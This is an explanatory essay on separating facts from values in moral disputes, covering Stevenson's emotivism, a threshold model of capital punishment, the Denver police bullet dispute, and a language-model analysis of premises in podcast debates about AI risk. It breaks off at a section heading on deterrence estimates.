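# Separating Facts from Values in Moral Disputes

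## What did Stevenson mean by disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude?

Moral disputes are about what is good or right, or what someone ought to do, but most are also partly about facts. Suppose two parents disagree over whether their fourteen-year-old daughter should play rugby. The mother thinks the game causes many lasting injuries at that age, while the father thinks such injuries are rare. Medical records could show who is closer to the truth. But the parents may also disagree about how much risk a child's pleasure in a sport is worth, and about whether a fourteen-year-old girl should make the final decision, and medical records cannot settle those questions.

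Questions about injury rates, about what causes what, and about what will happen next are questions of fact, which evidence could in principle settle. Questions about how much a risk matters, or about who should decide, are questions of value. A mixed dispute is a dispute about what to do in which people disagree about both facts and values. Much of the philosophical interest in separating the two goes back to David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The usual lesson is that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Even if the parents knew the exact chance of a broken bone, nothing would follow about whether their daughter should play until one of them added a premise about how bad a broken bone is.

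Hume's gap leaves it unclear what the parents are doing when they argue across it. The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) gave an influential answer in his book *Ethics and Language* (1944) and in "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement" (1948), the first essay in his *Facts and Values* (1963). He begins by distinguishing two senses of the word "disagreement".

Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is content to leave the other's belief alone, as when doctors disagree about the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours a thing, the other opposes it or favours it less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. An attitude here is any psychological disposition to be for or against something, including love, hate, approval and disapproval. Two friends who want to dine together but prefer different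 restaurants disagree in attitude, even if they agree about the prices, the menu and the quality of the soup. Incompatible beliefs cannot both be true, while opposed attitudes can both be sincere but cannot both be satisfied.

Taken literally, the condition about not leaving the other person alone implies that two people who have never heard of each other cannot disagree, which seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* reports that Michael Ridge separates Stevenson's official account from a looser "Stevensonian" one, which requires only that the beliefs or attitudes conflict. The entry itself suggests that Stevenson meant to describe the activity of having a disagreement rather than the state of being in one. That is plausible, since he wrote in 1944 of people who differ in attitude but are too timid, or too careful with their time, to make an issue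 of it. The looser account is more useful for public controversies, in which most of the parties never meet.

Either kind of disagreement can occur without the other. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes two medical researchers who both want to cure a disease and disagree only about whether a proposed treatment would work. In a second case, they agree about exactly what two treatments would do for two diseases, but there is money for only one. If they disagree about which to fund, more laboratory work on the treatments is unlikely to settle the dispute.

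### The wage dispute

Stevenson's main example is an argument between a union and a company. The union's representative says the workers ought to be paid more, and the company's representative replies that they ought not to be. The two clearly disagree in attitude. They probably also disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, how much the workers are suffering, what the company earns, and how much it could pay and still make a profit. Stevenson thinks moral arguments typically involve both kinds of disagreement, but that disagreement in attitude has priority because it determines which beliefs are relevant and when the argument is over.

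In Stevenson's view, a fact is relevant to a dispute if it might change what either side wants. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will answer that this may be true but is beside the point. Wages paid then, in quite different circumstances, are unlikely to change what either side now wants. Figures on the present cost of living might well do so, and so both sides will fight over them. Relevance therefore depends on who is arguing. If one of the company's directors deeply revered tradition, the old wage scale might move him, and it would then become relevant.

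The dispute would end if the company came to favour the higher wage, even if it still disputed the union's figures on living costs. The union would accept the rise and stop arguing over the figures, at least until the next round of negotiations. If the two sides agreed on every figure but still wanted different wages, neither would consider the matter closed. They might look for further facts, work on each other's emotions, agree to arbitration, or give up on peaceful means altogether.

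This seems right as a description of bargaining, provided we distinguish an end to resistance from an end to disagreement. A company that gives in to a threatened strike may still disapprove of the new wage as strongly as before, so the disagreement in attitude survives even though the company has stopped resisting. Nor does the end of an argument show that it reached the right conclusion. Stevenson does not claim that it does, because he is only describing how people argue.

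The wage dispute is also more combative than much moral discussion. Stevenson conceded this in the 1948 essay, remarking that people often want to reconsider their own attitudes as much as to change anyone else's. In a retrospective essay of 1963, he regretted having said so little about personal uncertainty. His later example is a Mr. Z, who cannot decide how to vote. One candidate backs a measure that would make Mr. Z richer and leave the community worse off. Mr. Z is tempted, and ashamed of being tempted. He lacks no information about the measure but is undecided because his attitudes conflict with one another, much as the union's attitudes conflict with the company's.

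### Attitudes as a subject and attitudes in conflict

Disagreement in attitude is easy to confuse with disagreement about attitudes. Stevenson observes that people can hold opposed beliefs about attitudes without having opposed attitudes, just as they can hold opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds. For example, Mr. A believes that most voters will favour a proposed tax, and Mr. B believes that they will not. The two men disagree in belief about the voters' attitudes, which a poll could settle, and they may both loathe the tax themselves.

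The point matters because many earlier philosophers had treated moral judgments as reports about attitudes. On Stevenson's admittedly simplified reading, Hume took "good" to mean roughly "approved by most people". Others took it to mean approved by the speaker or the speaker's community. If the group can vary from speaker to speaker, much moral argument turns out to be an illusion. When one man calls socialised medicine good, meaning that certain people approve of it, and another calls it bad, meaning that certain other people disapprove, both may be correct and they have nothing to argue about.

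Stevenson's own theory, which philosophers call emotivism, avoids this result. It holds that a speaker who calls something good is mainly expressing approval of it and inviting others to share that approval. On this view, one man is praising and the other disparaging the same thing, so they really do disagree. Stevenson compared the difference between the older theories and his own to that between "describing a desert and irrigating it". He thought that moral words usually carry some factual content, unlike pure exclamations such as "hurrah", but that this content shifts from speaker to speaker. In his view, moral words are suited to moral argument because they influence attitudes.

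### What science can settle

If attitudes have this priority, then science can end a moral argument only indirectly, by changing beliefs that go on to change attitudes. Stevenson explained how this happens in a 1950 essay. Suppose someone is undecided about a policy and then learns that it will have a certain consequence. They will approve of the policy more if they approve of the consequence, and less if they disapprove of it. If they don't care about the consequence, the discovery will only satisfy their curiosity. Similarly, a child who learns that a live coal burns stops wanting to touch it, but only because the new belief connects the coal with being burnt, which the child already dislikes.

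Whether an audit could settle the wage dispute therefore depends on why the company opposes the rise. If its representative opposes it only because she believes it would bankrupt the firm, and the accounts show that it would not, she no longer has a reason to oppose it. If she opposes it because she thinks profits belong to the shareholders, a healthy set of accounts gives her no reason to drop her opposition. The residue of a dispute is the disagreement that would remain if the parties agreed on all the relevant facts. In the first case there is no residue, and in the second the residue is nearly the entire dispute.

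Stevenson argues that people could always still disagree in attitude after they come to agree in belief. It is at least logically possible for two people to share every belief, make no error of reasoning and overlook no evidence, and still differ in attitude because they differ in temperament, early training or social status. In 1948 he declined to guess whether this was likely. Two years later he suspected that reasoning would often bring people's attitudes together, but he could not be sure that it always would. He thought it was useful to assume that agreement on the facts will produce agreement on values, because the assumption keeps people looking for mistakes in one another's beliefs when they might otherwise resort to exhortation, but he saw no evidence that made it probable. Whether it is true is an empirical question, and experimenters have since studied it.

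Yale refused Stevenson tenure soon after *Ethics and Language* appeared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the apparent reason was his conclusion that some moral disputes may have no rational resolution, which was unpopular with readers who had the atrocities of the Second World War in mind. He claimed only that reasoning may fail to bring people together, not that it usually fails or that people should stop trying.

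### Reasons, persuasion and persuasive definition

*Ethics and Language* divides the verbal means of changing attitudes into reasons and persuasion. A reason, in the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is any factual statement that a speaker considers likely to alter attitudes. Some reasons work by exposing an inconsistency. A man who says it is always wrong to break a promise will have to retreat when someone reminds him of broken promises that he does not mind. Other reasons appeal to something else the hearer cares about. For example, a speaker might tell a supporter of a tax bill that it will burden the poor and hardly touch the rich, or tell someone who admires a man's kindness to an elderly friend that the man is after the inheritance. Such a statement succeeds only if the hearer believes it and objects to what it describes.

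None of this closes Hume's gap. On Stevenson's account, a factual reason neither entails a moral judgment nor makes it probable, because the judgment expresses an attitude, and a statement of fact can be related to an attitude only causally. We can use logic to test whether the bill would burden the poor, but the step from there to opposing the bill is "nonlogical", which he distinguishes from illogical.

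Persuasion changes attitudes without first changing beliefs, through the emotional force of words and through metaphor, rhythm, tone of voice and gesture. If everyone already accepts that a soldier acted in spite of his fear, calling the act courageous encourages admiration without adding information. Speeches usually combine persuasion with reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Martin Luther King's address to the 1963 March on Washington, which gave listeners reasons by specifying injustices and also moved them by sheer repetition.

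Stevenson thought persuasion was legitimate, even vital, but he objected to persuasion presented as analysis. His best-known example is the persuasive definition, which he discussed in a 1938 essay. Such a definition redirects people's attitudes by giving a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional charge. He imagines a community in which "cultured" once meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People came to admire these qualities, and the word became a compliment. Then a man who cared little for mere reading and museum visits announced that the *real* meaning of "culture" was imaginative sensitivity. He was trying to move the compliment, and the admiration that came with it, from one set of people to another without reporting any new fact about them.

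The words "real" and "true" often show that a definition is meant to influence attitudes. When nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet", they were withholding an honour from a man whose verses everyone could read. Stevenson scorns the reply that this is a mere matter of definition, because to decide whether to agree with the critics, one has to know Pope's works and one's own mind about them. "The words are prizes", he says, which each man tries to award to the qualities of his own choice.

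Persuasive definitions make it harder to separate facts from values because they make an evaluative question look like a question about what a word means or what a thing really is. Two people may argue about whether a policy is true justice while agreeing on all its effects. *Ethics and Language* offers a rough test, which is to put a neutral description beside the charged word, such as "government where rule is by popular vote" beside "democracy", and see how much emotional force is lost. If the parties still disagree when they use only the neutral description, they can see what they are disagreeing about. A neutral substitute may be hard to find for words such as "cruel" or "harmful", which philosophers call thick terms because they describe and evaluate at once.

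### Brandt's objection

The 1944 definition of a reason is very broad, and Richard Brandt, another American moral philosopher, objected that a belief can change someone's attitude without being morally relevant to the question. Suppose the company's representative warms to the wage claim when she learns that the union's negotiator went to her old school. The statement about the school is factual and true, and a shrewd negotiator might well expect it to win her over. By the definition, it is therefore a reason for higher wages, yet hardly anyone would say it bears on what the workers ought to earn.

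Stevenson had left himself a little room to reply, since he added in 1944 that a reason in his sense need not be a "valid" one. A lecture he gave in 1962 contains the material for a proper answer to Brandt, although he did not present it as one. In it he admits that his earlier work had been misleading about justification, and he tries to say what it means for a fact to justify a moral judgment. In his example, Mr. Pro favours a sharply progressive income tax because it would take more from the rich and leave less of the burden on the poor. Mr. Con agrees that it would, but thinks this is a reason against the tax, since the rich are heavily burdened already. The example raises the question of what they disagree about.

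Stevenson holds that to call a fact a justification is to make a further moral judgment. In his example, a man excuses himself for accepting a bribe on the ground that his associates did the same. To reply that this is no justification amounts to saying that taking a bribe is no less wrong when others do it, which is an ordinary moral claim. Stevenson rejects the alternative view that a fact justifies a judgment when believing the fact would in practice incline people of a certain sort to accept the judgment. On that view, two men arguing over a justification could each be right about the people he had in mind, and they would not actually disagree. Stevenson had rejected the older theories of "good" for the same reason.

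In the old school example, the belief about the negotiator's schooling does move the representative. Anyone who denies that it justifies the rise is making a moral judgment that school ties should not count in setting wages. Stevenson can make that judgment as well as anyone, so he can distinguish what moves people from what ought to move them, as he must to meet Brandt's objection.

One drawback of Stevenson's position is that emotivism, as a theory of moral language, can't identify any mistake made by someone who sincerely thinks that school ties *should* count. His position also faces a possible regress, because each judgment about justification seems to need its own justification. Stevenson replies that the regress troubles only someone who begins by distrusting every attitude at once, which nobody does. People start from attitudes they trust, and reasons redirect those attitudes. This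 is a fair account of how people proceed, but it won't satisfy a critic who wants to know whether the attitudes they started from were any good.

Deciding which facts are relevant to a mixed dispute is therefore partly evaluative, even when the facts are beyond doubt. Mr. Pro and Mr. Con share a forecast but draw opposite conclusions from it, and in the case of the old school the parties might agree on a fact but disagree about whether it should enter the discussion. In 1948 Stevenson had treated relevance as a matter of which facts would actually change someone's attitude. The 1962 lecture shows that this account is incomplete, because people also argue about which facts should change attitudes.

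### Does the distinction need emotivism?

Brand Blanshard objected to emotivism in 1949 with the example of a man who says with great feeling that an animal's agony in a trap was a bad thing, and repeats the remark a week later, when the feeling has faded. The man seems to be making the same point both times, so the feeling can hardly be what he meant to express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts objections of this type among the more serious challenges to the theory. To readers who wanted some moral truth to guide their attitudes, Stevenson replied, "I can only answer that I do not understand", which is candid but offers little argument. If the distinction between the two kinds of disagreement depended on emotivism, it would be doubtful too.

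An obvious test of Stevenson's distinction is whether a moral realist can use it. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or practises. Tersman (2021) explains in *Moral Disagreement* that realists take moral convictions to be beliefs. If Jane thinks that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, they hold incompatible beliefs, just as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. On this view, all moral disagreement is disagreement in belief, so Stevenson's distinction seems to disappear.

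But a realist can easily redraw the distinction as one between non-moral and moral beliefs. Jane and Eric may disagree about how much farm animals suffer, a non-moral matter, and also about whether that suffering outweighs the pleasure of a meal, a moral one. Björnsson, in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, similarly divides disputes about what we owe to refugees and the poor into disagreement about how help affects those who give or receive it and disagreement about what people owe to others given those effects. This division doesn't presuppose emotivism. Tersman adds that realists and their opponents can also agree on much of the psychology, including that moral disagreements typically come with clashing desires and often stem from conflicting beliefs about non-moral facts.

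Stevenson and realists differ over the moral disagreement that can remain once people agree on the facts. For Stevenson, two people who share all the facts and reason without error may simply differ in attitude. Each can still call the other's attitude wrong, but doing so expresses an attitude, and no further inquiry is guaranteed to bring them to agree. For a realist, at least one of Jane and Eric is mistaken, even though they agree on the facts about farm animals. Tersman lists sources of such mistakes that realists have proposed, including self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection. For example, a landlord and a tenant may agree on every fact about the housing market and still disagree about whether rent control is just. A realist will want to know how much the landlord's financial interest has influenced the landlord's moral view.

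A realist therefore has reason to distinguish the residue of a dispute from what Tersman calls radical disagreement, which would persist even if the parties were free of all such shortcomings. A dispute can have a large residue but no radical disagreement, if bias or thoughtlessness explains all the disagreement that remains after the parties agree on the facts. Anyone who calls the residue a mere difference of values is accepting emotivism, or something close to it, and needs an argument for that. A realist who attributes a particular residue to error likewise needs to give some account of who made the error and how.

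Another possibility, awkward for realists, is that the parties are not judging the same thing. Björnsson compares two pairs of people. Two people who each multiply 936 by 724 are trying to get the same thing right, so if they reach the same answer, they have both succeeded or both failed. Two hungry people looking for something tasty in a vending machine are each concerned with their own taste, so they may reach opposite verdicts and both succeed. Moral judgments might resemble either case. Björnsson finds little positive reason to assume that people with fundamentally different conceptions of what makes an act obligatory are all trying to get the same thing right.

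If they are not, then Jane's and Eric's beliefs may both be true, and what remains of their dispute contains no contradiction. Jane and Eric are still opposed, because Jane wants people to stop eating meat and Eric does not. Tersman notes that this is why some relativists, who hold that the truth of a moral judgment varies with the standards of a person or group, have borrowed the idea that moral disagreement is a clash of attitudes, while still treating moral judgments as beliefs.

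## How can a mixed dispute be taken apart?

Realists and their opponents disagree about the nature of any moral disagreement that remains once the facts are settled, but both need a way to find out how much remains. One simple procedure is to list the premises each side relies on, sort them by type, ask each side whether it would change its view if a disputed fact turned out otherwise, and state the disagreement that is left.

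Suppose three state legislators are arguing about capital punishment. Daniel wants to keep it. He says murderers deserve to die, executions deter other people from killing, and courts almost never condemn the wrong person. Ruth wants to abolish it. She says it is bad for the state to kill a prisoner, even a guilty one, that executions prevent few murders if any, and that some of the people executed are innocent. Miriam sides with Ruth, but her only reason is that the state must never kill a prisoner.

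### Listing and sorting the premises

The list should include unstated premises. Daniel's argument needs one, because a person might agree that murderers deserve to die and still doubt that the state should kill them. Ruth's argument depends on how much worse it is to execute an innocent person than a guilty one, which she has not said.

The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond spent part of his career trying to resolve policy disputes. He and a colleague observed that people argue not only about who gets what, but also about what is or was the case, what will be, what ought to be, and what to do (quoted in Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts premises more finely, into five types. A factual premise states what is or was the case, for example that 4 per cent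 of the people a state executes are innocent. A forecast states what will happen, for example that juries will pass ten death sentences next year. A causal premise states that one thing brings about or prevents another, as when Daniel says that executions deter murder. An evaluative premise calls something good or bad, and a definitional premise fixes what a word covers.

Facts, forecasts and causes belong to the factual part of a dispute, and evaluative premises to the evaluative part. Definitions can belong to either. Imagine a getaway driver who waits outside while his partner shoots a shopkeeper, in a state whose law makes both men guilty of murder. If Ruth calls the driver innocent and Daniel does not, they will report different percentages of innocent people among those executed, even if they agree about everything that happened. They can resolve this by giving one figure for each definition.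 If they keep arguing about who deserves the word "innocent", they are probably having the kind of evaluative argument Stevenson had in mind when he called words prizes.

Thick terms such as "cruel" also need to be divided. "Execution is cruel" combines a claim about how much prisoners suffer with a judgment about how bad it is to make them suffer that much. Separating the two lets us test the first against evidence, though philosophers disagree about whether every thick term can be divided so cleanly. Sorting facts from values does not have to remove every value judgment. A study can count prevented murders as a benefit because nobody in the legislature will dispute its assumption that murder is bad.

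Some premises are factual even though they are very hard to prove. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, points out that it is inherently hard to show that something has no effect. He imagines an opponent of apple juice who claims that drinking five gallons a year is harmful. The juice's defenders would dispute this but would struggle to prove that it does no harm at all. Ruth would have the same trouble proving that no execution has ever deterred anyone, though whether she needs to prove it depends on her values.

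### Finding the threshold

A small formula shows why. Let *d* be the number of murders that each execution prevents, and *e* the share of executed people who are innocent. Both are matters of fact. Three other numbers express a person's values: *v* is the weight of a murder victim's life, *c* is the weight against killing a guilty person, and *w* is the weight of killing an innocent one. The person supports execution if

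*d·v* ≥ *c* + *e·w*

The left-hand side is the good that an execution does by preventing murders. The right-hand side is everything that counts against it, which is the killing itself plus the chance that the prisoner was innocent multiplied by how bad that would be. Dividing both sides by *v* gives the person's threshold, (*c* + *e·w*)/*v*, which is the smallest number of murders an execution would have to prevent for them to support it. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so we can set *v* at 1 and measure the other weights in victims' lives.

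Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree that *e* is 0.04 and that *w* is 5. The risk of killing an innocent person then adds 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 to the case against each execution. Ruth thinks that killing a guilty prisoner is as bad as the loss of a victim, so her *c* is 1 and her threshold is 1.2. She would vote to keep the death penalty if every ten executions prevented at least twelve murders.

Daniel is a retributivist, who thinks that giving murderers what they deserve is good in itself. For him *c* is negative. If it is −0.5, his threshold is −0.3. A negative *d* would mean that executions cause murders, perhaps by setting an example of violence, and Daniel would put up with as many as three extra murders for every ten executions. (Strictly, *c* should apply only to the 96 per cent who are guilty, but that correction moves the two thresholds only to 1.16 and −0.28.)

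Miriam has no threshold, so even an enormous *c* would misrepresent her view. Someone whose *c* was 1,000 would still accept an execution that prevented 1,001 murders, but Miriam would not.

Suppose that the best studies leave open any value of *d* between 0 and 2. (The range is invented, and real estimates are much disputed.) Ruth's threshold lies inside this range, so she has good reason to read the studies. Daniel would support execution at every value in the range and Miriam at none, so neither has any reason to change sides whatever the studies find. Evidence about deterrence matters only to people whose threshold lies in the plausible range. Ruth's position is also easier to defend than it first seemed. She needs evidence only that each execution prevents fewer than 1.2 murders, not proof that executions deter nobody. Mazur's apple-juice drinkers, by contrast, would have to prove that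 the juice is harmless.

A study of wrongful convictions could change Daniel's vote, even though a study of deterrence could not. If executions prevent no murders, he will support them only if 5*e* is at most 0.5, meaning that at most one in ten of the people executed is innocent. We therefore have to ask separately about each disputed fact whether it would make someone change sides.

The same fact can also change people's thresholds by very different amounts. If *e* turns out to be 0.04 when everyone had thought it was 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.15 for someone whose *w* is 5 and by 1.5 for someone whose *w* is 50. A report on wrongful convictions may therefore turn the second person against the death penalty but have little effect on the first, even if both understood it correctly.

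Daniel and Ruth differ only over *c*, that is, over whether the death of a guilty murderer counts for or against an execution. This difference divides their votes only if *d* is at least −0.3 but below 1.2. If they both came to believe that each execution prevents two murders, they would both vote to keep the death penalty despite disagreeing about desert. How much of a policy dispute remains once people agree on the facts therefore depends partly on what the facts are. Ruth and Miriam now vote the same way, but strong evidence of deterrence would lead them to vote differently.

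The formula leaves out the cost of trials, the feelings of victims' families and racial bias in sentencing, among other things. Extra terms could cover some of these. A more serious worry is that people may not have stable weights to report. They can instead say how many murders each execution would have to prevent before they supported it, but their answer may change with the wording of the question or from day to day.

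Dhami and Mumpower describe laboratory experiments that give some support to this worry. Pairs of people with conflicting rules for judging a set of problems had to agree on joint answers. Over many trials their rules grew more alike, but the conflict persisted because each person applied the new rule less consistently. This inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than the differences between the rules did. Researchers use the term "false disagreement" when people agree in principle but disagree in practice because they apply their rules inconsistently. The problems had correct answers, so the results don't show that people are equally inconsistent about values. Still, it would be wise to ask for a threshold several times, in different words, before treating a gap between two thresholds as a difference in values.

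### The Denver police bullets

Hammond and Leonard Adelman tried a version of this procedure on a real dispute and published the results in *Science* in 1976. In 1974, the Denver police had wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they said too often left a wounded person able to fire back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. Supporters argued that it flattened on impact, so it would stop people more reliably, penetrate less deeply and be less likely to ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, replied that hollow-points were simply outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which caused far worse injuries. The dispute led to proposed legislation, the 1974 *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (Denver Public Library).

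Both sides sought support from ballistics experts. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) says the trouble was that everyone argued for one bullet or another without separating what a bullet should accomplish from what particular bullets do. Politicians were making judgments about ballistics and ballistics experts were making judgments about policy, and both groups did so poorly.

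Hammond and Adelman first found out which effects of a bullet the policymakers cared about. There were three: the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those effects, which they could do without saying which bullet the city should buy. The policymakers had to decide how much each effect should count, but they could not agree. Hammond and Adelman suggested counting all three equally, and combined these weights with the experts' ratings to give each bullet an overall score.

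They found a bullet that was more likely than the standard one to stop a person from firing back, and less likely to injure that person seriously or to threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the bullet the chief had recommended. The City Council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

This was possible because, in the experts' ratings, injury and danger to bystanders both depended largely on how far a bullet penetrated, while stopping a person from firing back depended on the width of the entry wound. A bullet could therefore protect officers better without doing more damage. Much of the dispute had rested on a trade-off that the city could largely avoid, and the parties learned this without first settling how to weigh an officer's safety against a suspect's.

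The weights still mattered. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight bullets were beaten by some other bullet on the combination of stopping effectiveness and harm, so any system of weights would have picked one of the eight. Evidence alone could rule out the rest. Among the eight, bullets with greater stopping effectiveness also did more harm, so the choice depended on values.

Equal weighting was a substantive choice, not a neutral one. Because injury to suspects and danger to bystanders rose and fell together almost perfectly, giving each a third of the weight gave harm about two-thirds. Someone who cared mainly about police officers could fairly have objected. The close link between the two harms may also have hidden a disagreement. A councillor who cared only about suspects and one who cared only about bystanders would have favoured nearly the same bullets, a pattern that Dhami and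 Mumpower call false agreement.

Dawes had a general reason for not worrying much about weights. If two considerations are uncorrelated and you score a set of options twice, counting a different consideration double each time, the two sets of scores will have a correlation of 0.80, so they will rank the options in much the same way. But Dawes limits this claim to considerations that are not negatively correlated. If their correlation were −0.8, the two sets of scores would have no correlation at all. The moral disputes that last are often about options like these, where more of one good thing means less of another. Denver was lucky to avoid that trade-off by finding a bullet that improved on the old one in every respect its policymakers had named.

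In 1988 Adelman concluded that policymakers should be responsible for judgments of value and technical experts for judgments of fact, with an explicit method for combining the two. This seems sensible, but it gives considerable power to whoever lists the effects, because an effect left off the list gets a weight of zero. If some Denver residents cared about how hollow-point bullets would affect trust in the police, the scores did not reflect that concern.

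### Premises in the debate about AI risk

Hammond and Adelman could question the people whose dispute they were studying, but in most public controversies an observer has only a record of what people have said. Koçak and colleagues use large language models to break down the arguments in such a record. Their test case is the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence, drawn from episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists.

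The models first summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two of them, a DeepSeek model and Anthropic's Claude, then separately identify the guest's conclusions, list the premises for each one, label every premise with one of the five types, and record how the premises fit together. They also add premises that the argument needs but the guest left unstated. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares the two versions with the summary and produces the final one. This process produced 1,943 conclusions, each typically resting on four to seven premises.

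For three topics, Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They used the models to check whether the two conclusions conflicted or whether one person could hold both. The conclusions conflicted in 82 per cent of pairs about existential risk, but in only 37 per cent of pairs about jobs and 26 per cent of pairs about human relationships. For the pairs that conflicted, the researchers used the models to look for the premises that clashed and to pick out the root disagreements, meaning those that would not disappear if some other disagreement were resolved.

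The table gives each premise type's share of the root disagreements, with its share of all the premises in parentheses. If people were equally likely to disagree about every type of premise, the two figures would match.

| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Present and past facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 40.1% (28.6%) | 25.7% (10.7%) | 19.0% (38.6%) | 11.1% (16.6%) |
| Jobs | 37.8% (29.0%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |
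| Human relationships | 42.3% (24.0%) | 10.7% (12.1%) | 6.9% (34.2%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

(The 33.4 per cent for values in the last row is a share of all the disagreements, roots or not.)

In all three debates, the speakers disagreed about present and past facts much less than the number of such premises would suggest, and about causes more. Forecasts were a major source of disagreement about existential risk and the largest source about jobs. Values and definitions each caused more than their share of disagreement only in the debate about relationships, which was small, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. Neither excess was statistically significant, so this difference between the debates is suggestive at best.

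The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology is any guide when there may be no second chance.

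OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about the causal questions of whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action to help those it harms.

Evidence would do the least to resolve the dispute between Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes companion chatbots, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the good she set out to measure, but he does not contest her measurements showing that chatbots reduce loneliness.

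These findings depend on how accurately the models sorted the arguments. To check this, two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from thirty of the summaries and then judged the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and they had found arguments that the models missed. When they repeated the check with output from June 2026, they accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation.

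That is a clear improvement, but the test was limited. Both rounds used the same thirty summaries, which language models had written, and the students judged finished answers, which is easier than producing them. The exercise also covered only extracting arguments, not the later step of deciding where two arguments conflict. On that step, the first two models both found the conflict in about 69 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the debate. When they found the same conflict, they agreed about its type in 83 to 87 per cent of cases. Koçak and colleagues also tuned their instructions to this podcast, and warn that anyone using the method elsewhere would have to tune them again.

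The most important objection is that people often leave their values unstated, so working from transcripts may lead researchers to mistake silence for agreement. The models classified 42.5 per cent of evaluative premises as unstated, compared with about 9 per cent of factual ones. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover these premises and include them in the analysis. They also cite a study by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, who brought opposing experts on AI risk together for months and likewise traced the experts' disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes.

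The second reply is stronger. A model fills a gap in an argument with a premise that makes the argument coherent, but usually several premises would do that. If a speaker warns that AI might kill everyone, "human extinction is bad" would complete the argument, but so would a much more contentious claim about how small a chance of extinction is worth worrying about. The model may well supply the first premise, which nobody disputes.

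The method is also poorly suited to finding thresholds. It records a disagreement only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same proposition. If two guests both call extinction unacceptable, it records no disagreement, even if one would accept a 1 per cent chance of extinction in return for curing most diseases and the other would not accept one chance in a million. People rarely volunteer such figures in an interview. To find out whether LeCun and Yampolskiy differ in this way, someone would have to ask each what probability of catastrophe would make him oppose building the technology.

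## What can evidence settle about capital punishment?

In the imaginary legislature, Ruth would keep the death penalty if each execution prevented at least 1.2 murders, and Daniel might give it up if enough of the people executed were innocent. Economists have tried for fifty years to measure how many murders an execution prevents, and there is a good estimate of something close to the share of executed people who were innocent. Evidence can also show whether courts apply the penalty unequally and how much it costs.

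The question about deterrence is how many murders the death penalty prevents beyond those that life imprisonment would prevent, since nobody in the legislature proposes to let murderers go free. We cannot tell from theory whether this number is even positive. Executions may frighten some potential killers, but they may also encourage others by suggesting that killing is an acceptable response to a wrong, which criminologists call the brutalization effect. Someone who already faces execution also has little more to lose by killing a witness.

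### Ehrlich and the 1960s

The sociologist Thorsten Sellin compared murder rates in neighbouring American states from 1920 to 1963, and his results led many people to doubt that the death penalty deterred anyone. Isaac Ehrlich reopened the question in *The Deterrent Effect of Capital Punishment* (1975). He remarked that the moral arguments had hardly changed since the debate began, and that deterrence had attracted so much research partly because of its "objective nature". His statistical model related the national murder rate to the chances of arrest, conviction and execution, and to economic conditions such as unemployment. He concluded that each execution prevented seven or eight murders.

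The estimate quickly reached the Supreme Court, which had halted executions in 1972. Solicitor General Robert Bork cited it in 1976, and in *Gregg v. Georgia* the Court allowed executions to resume, although it said it had not relied on the statistics.

Peter Passell and John Taylor then applied Ehrlich's model to the years from 1935 to 1962 and found no deterrent effect. Ehrlich's result depended on the years from 1963 to 1969, when executions nearly stopped and the murder rate rose sharply. Much else changed in America in those years, and no one can tell from a single national series which changes affected the murder rate.

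*Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate* (Donohue and Wolfers 2006) compares the American murder rate with Canada's. Canada executed nobody after 1962, yet its murder rate rose sharply in the 1970s, just as the American rate did. Six American states had no death penalty at any time between 1960 and 2000, and their murder rates also rose and fell with those of the other states.

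The same check undermined a later finding that murder rises when states abolish the death penalty. Murder rates were on average 16 per cent higher in the two years after abolition than in the two years before, but Donohue and Wolfers found the same 16 per cent rise over the same years in states that had not abolished the death penalty.

### Eighteen lives per execution

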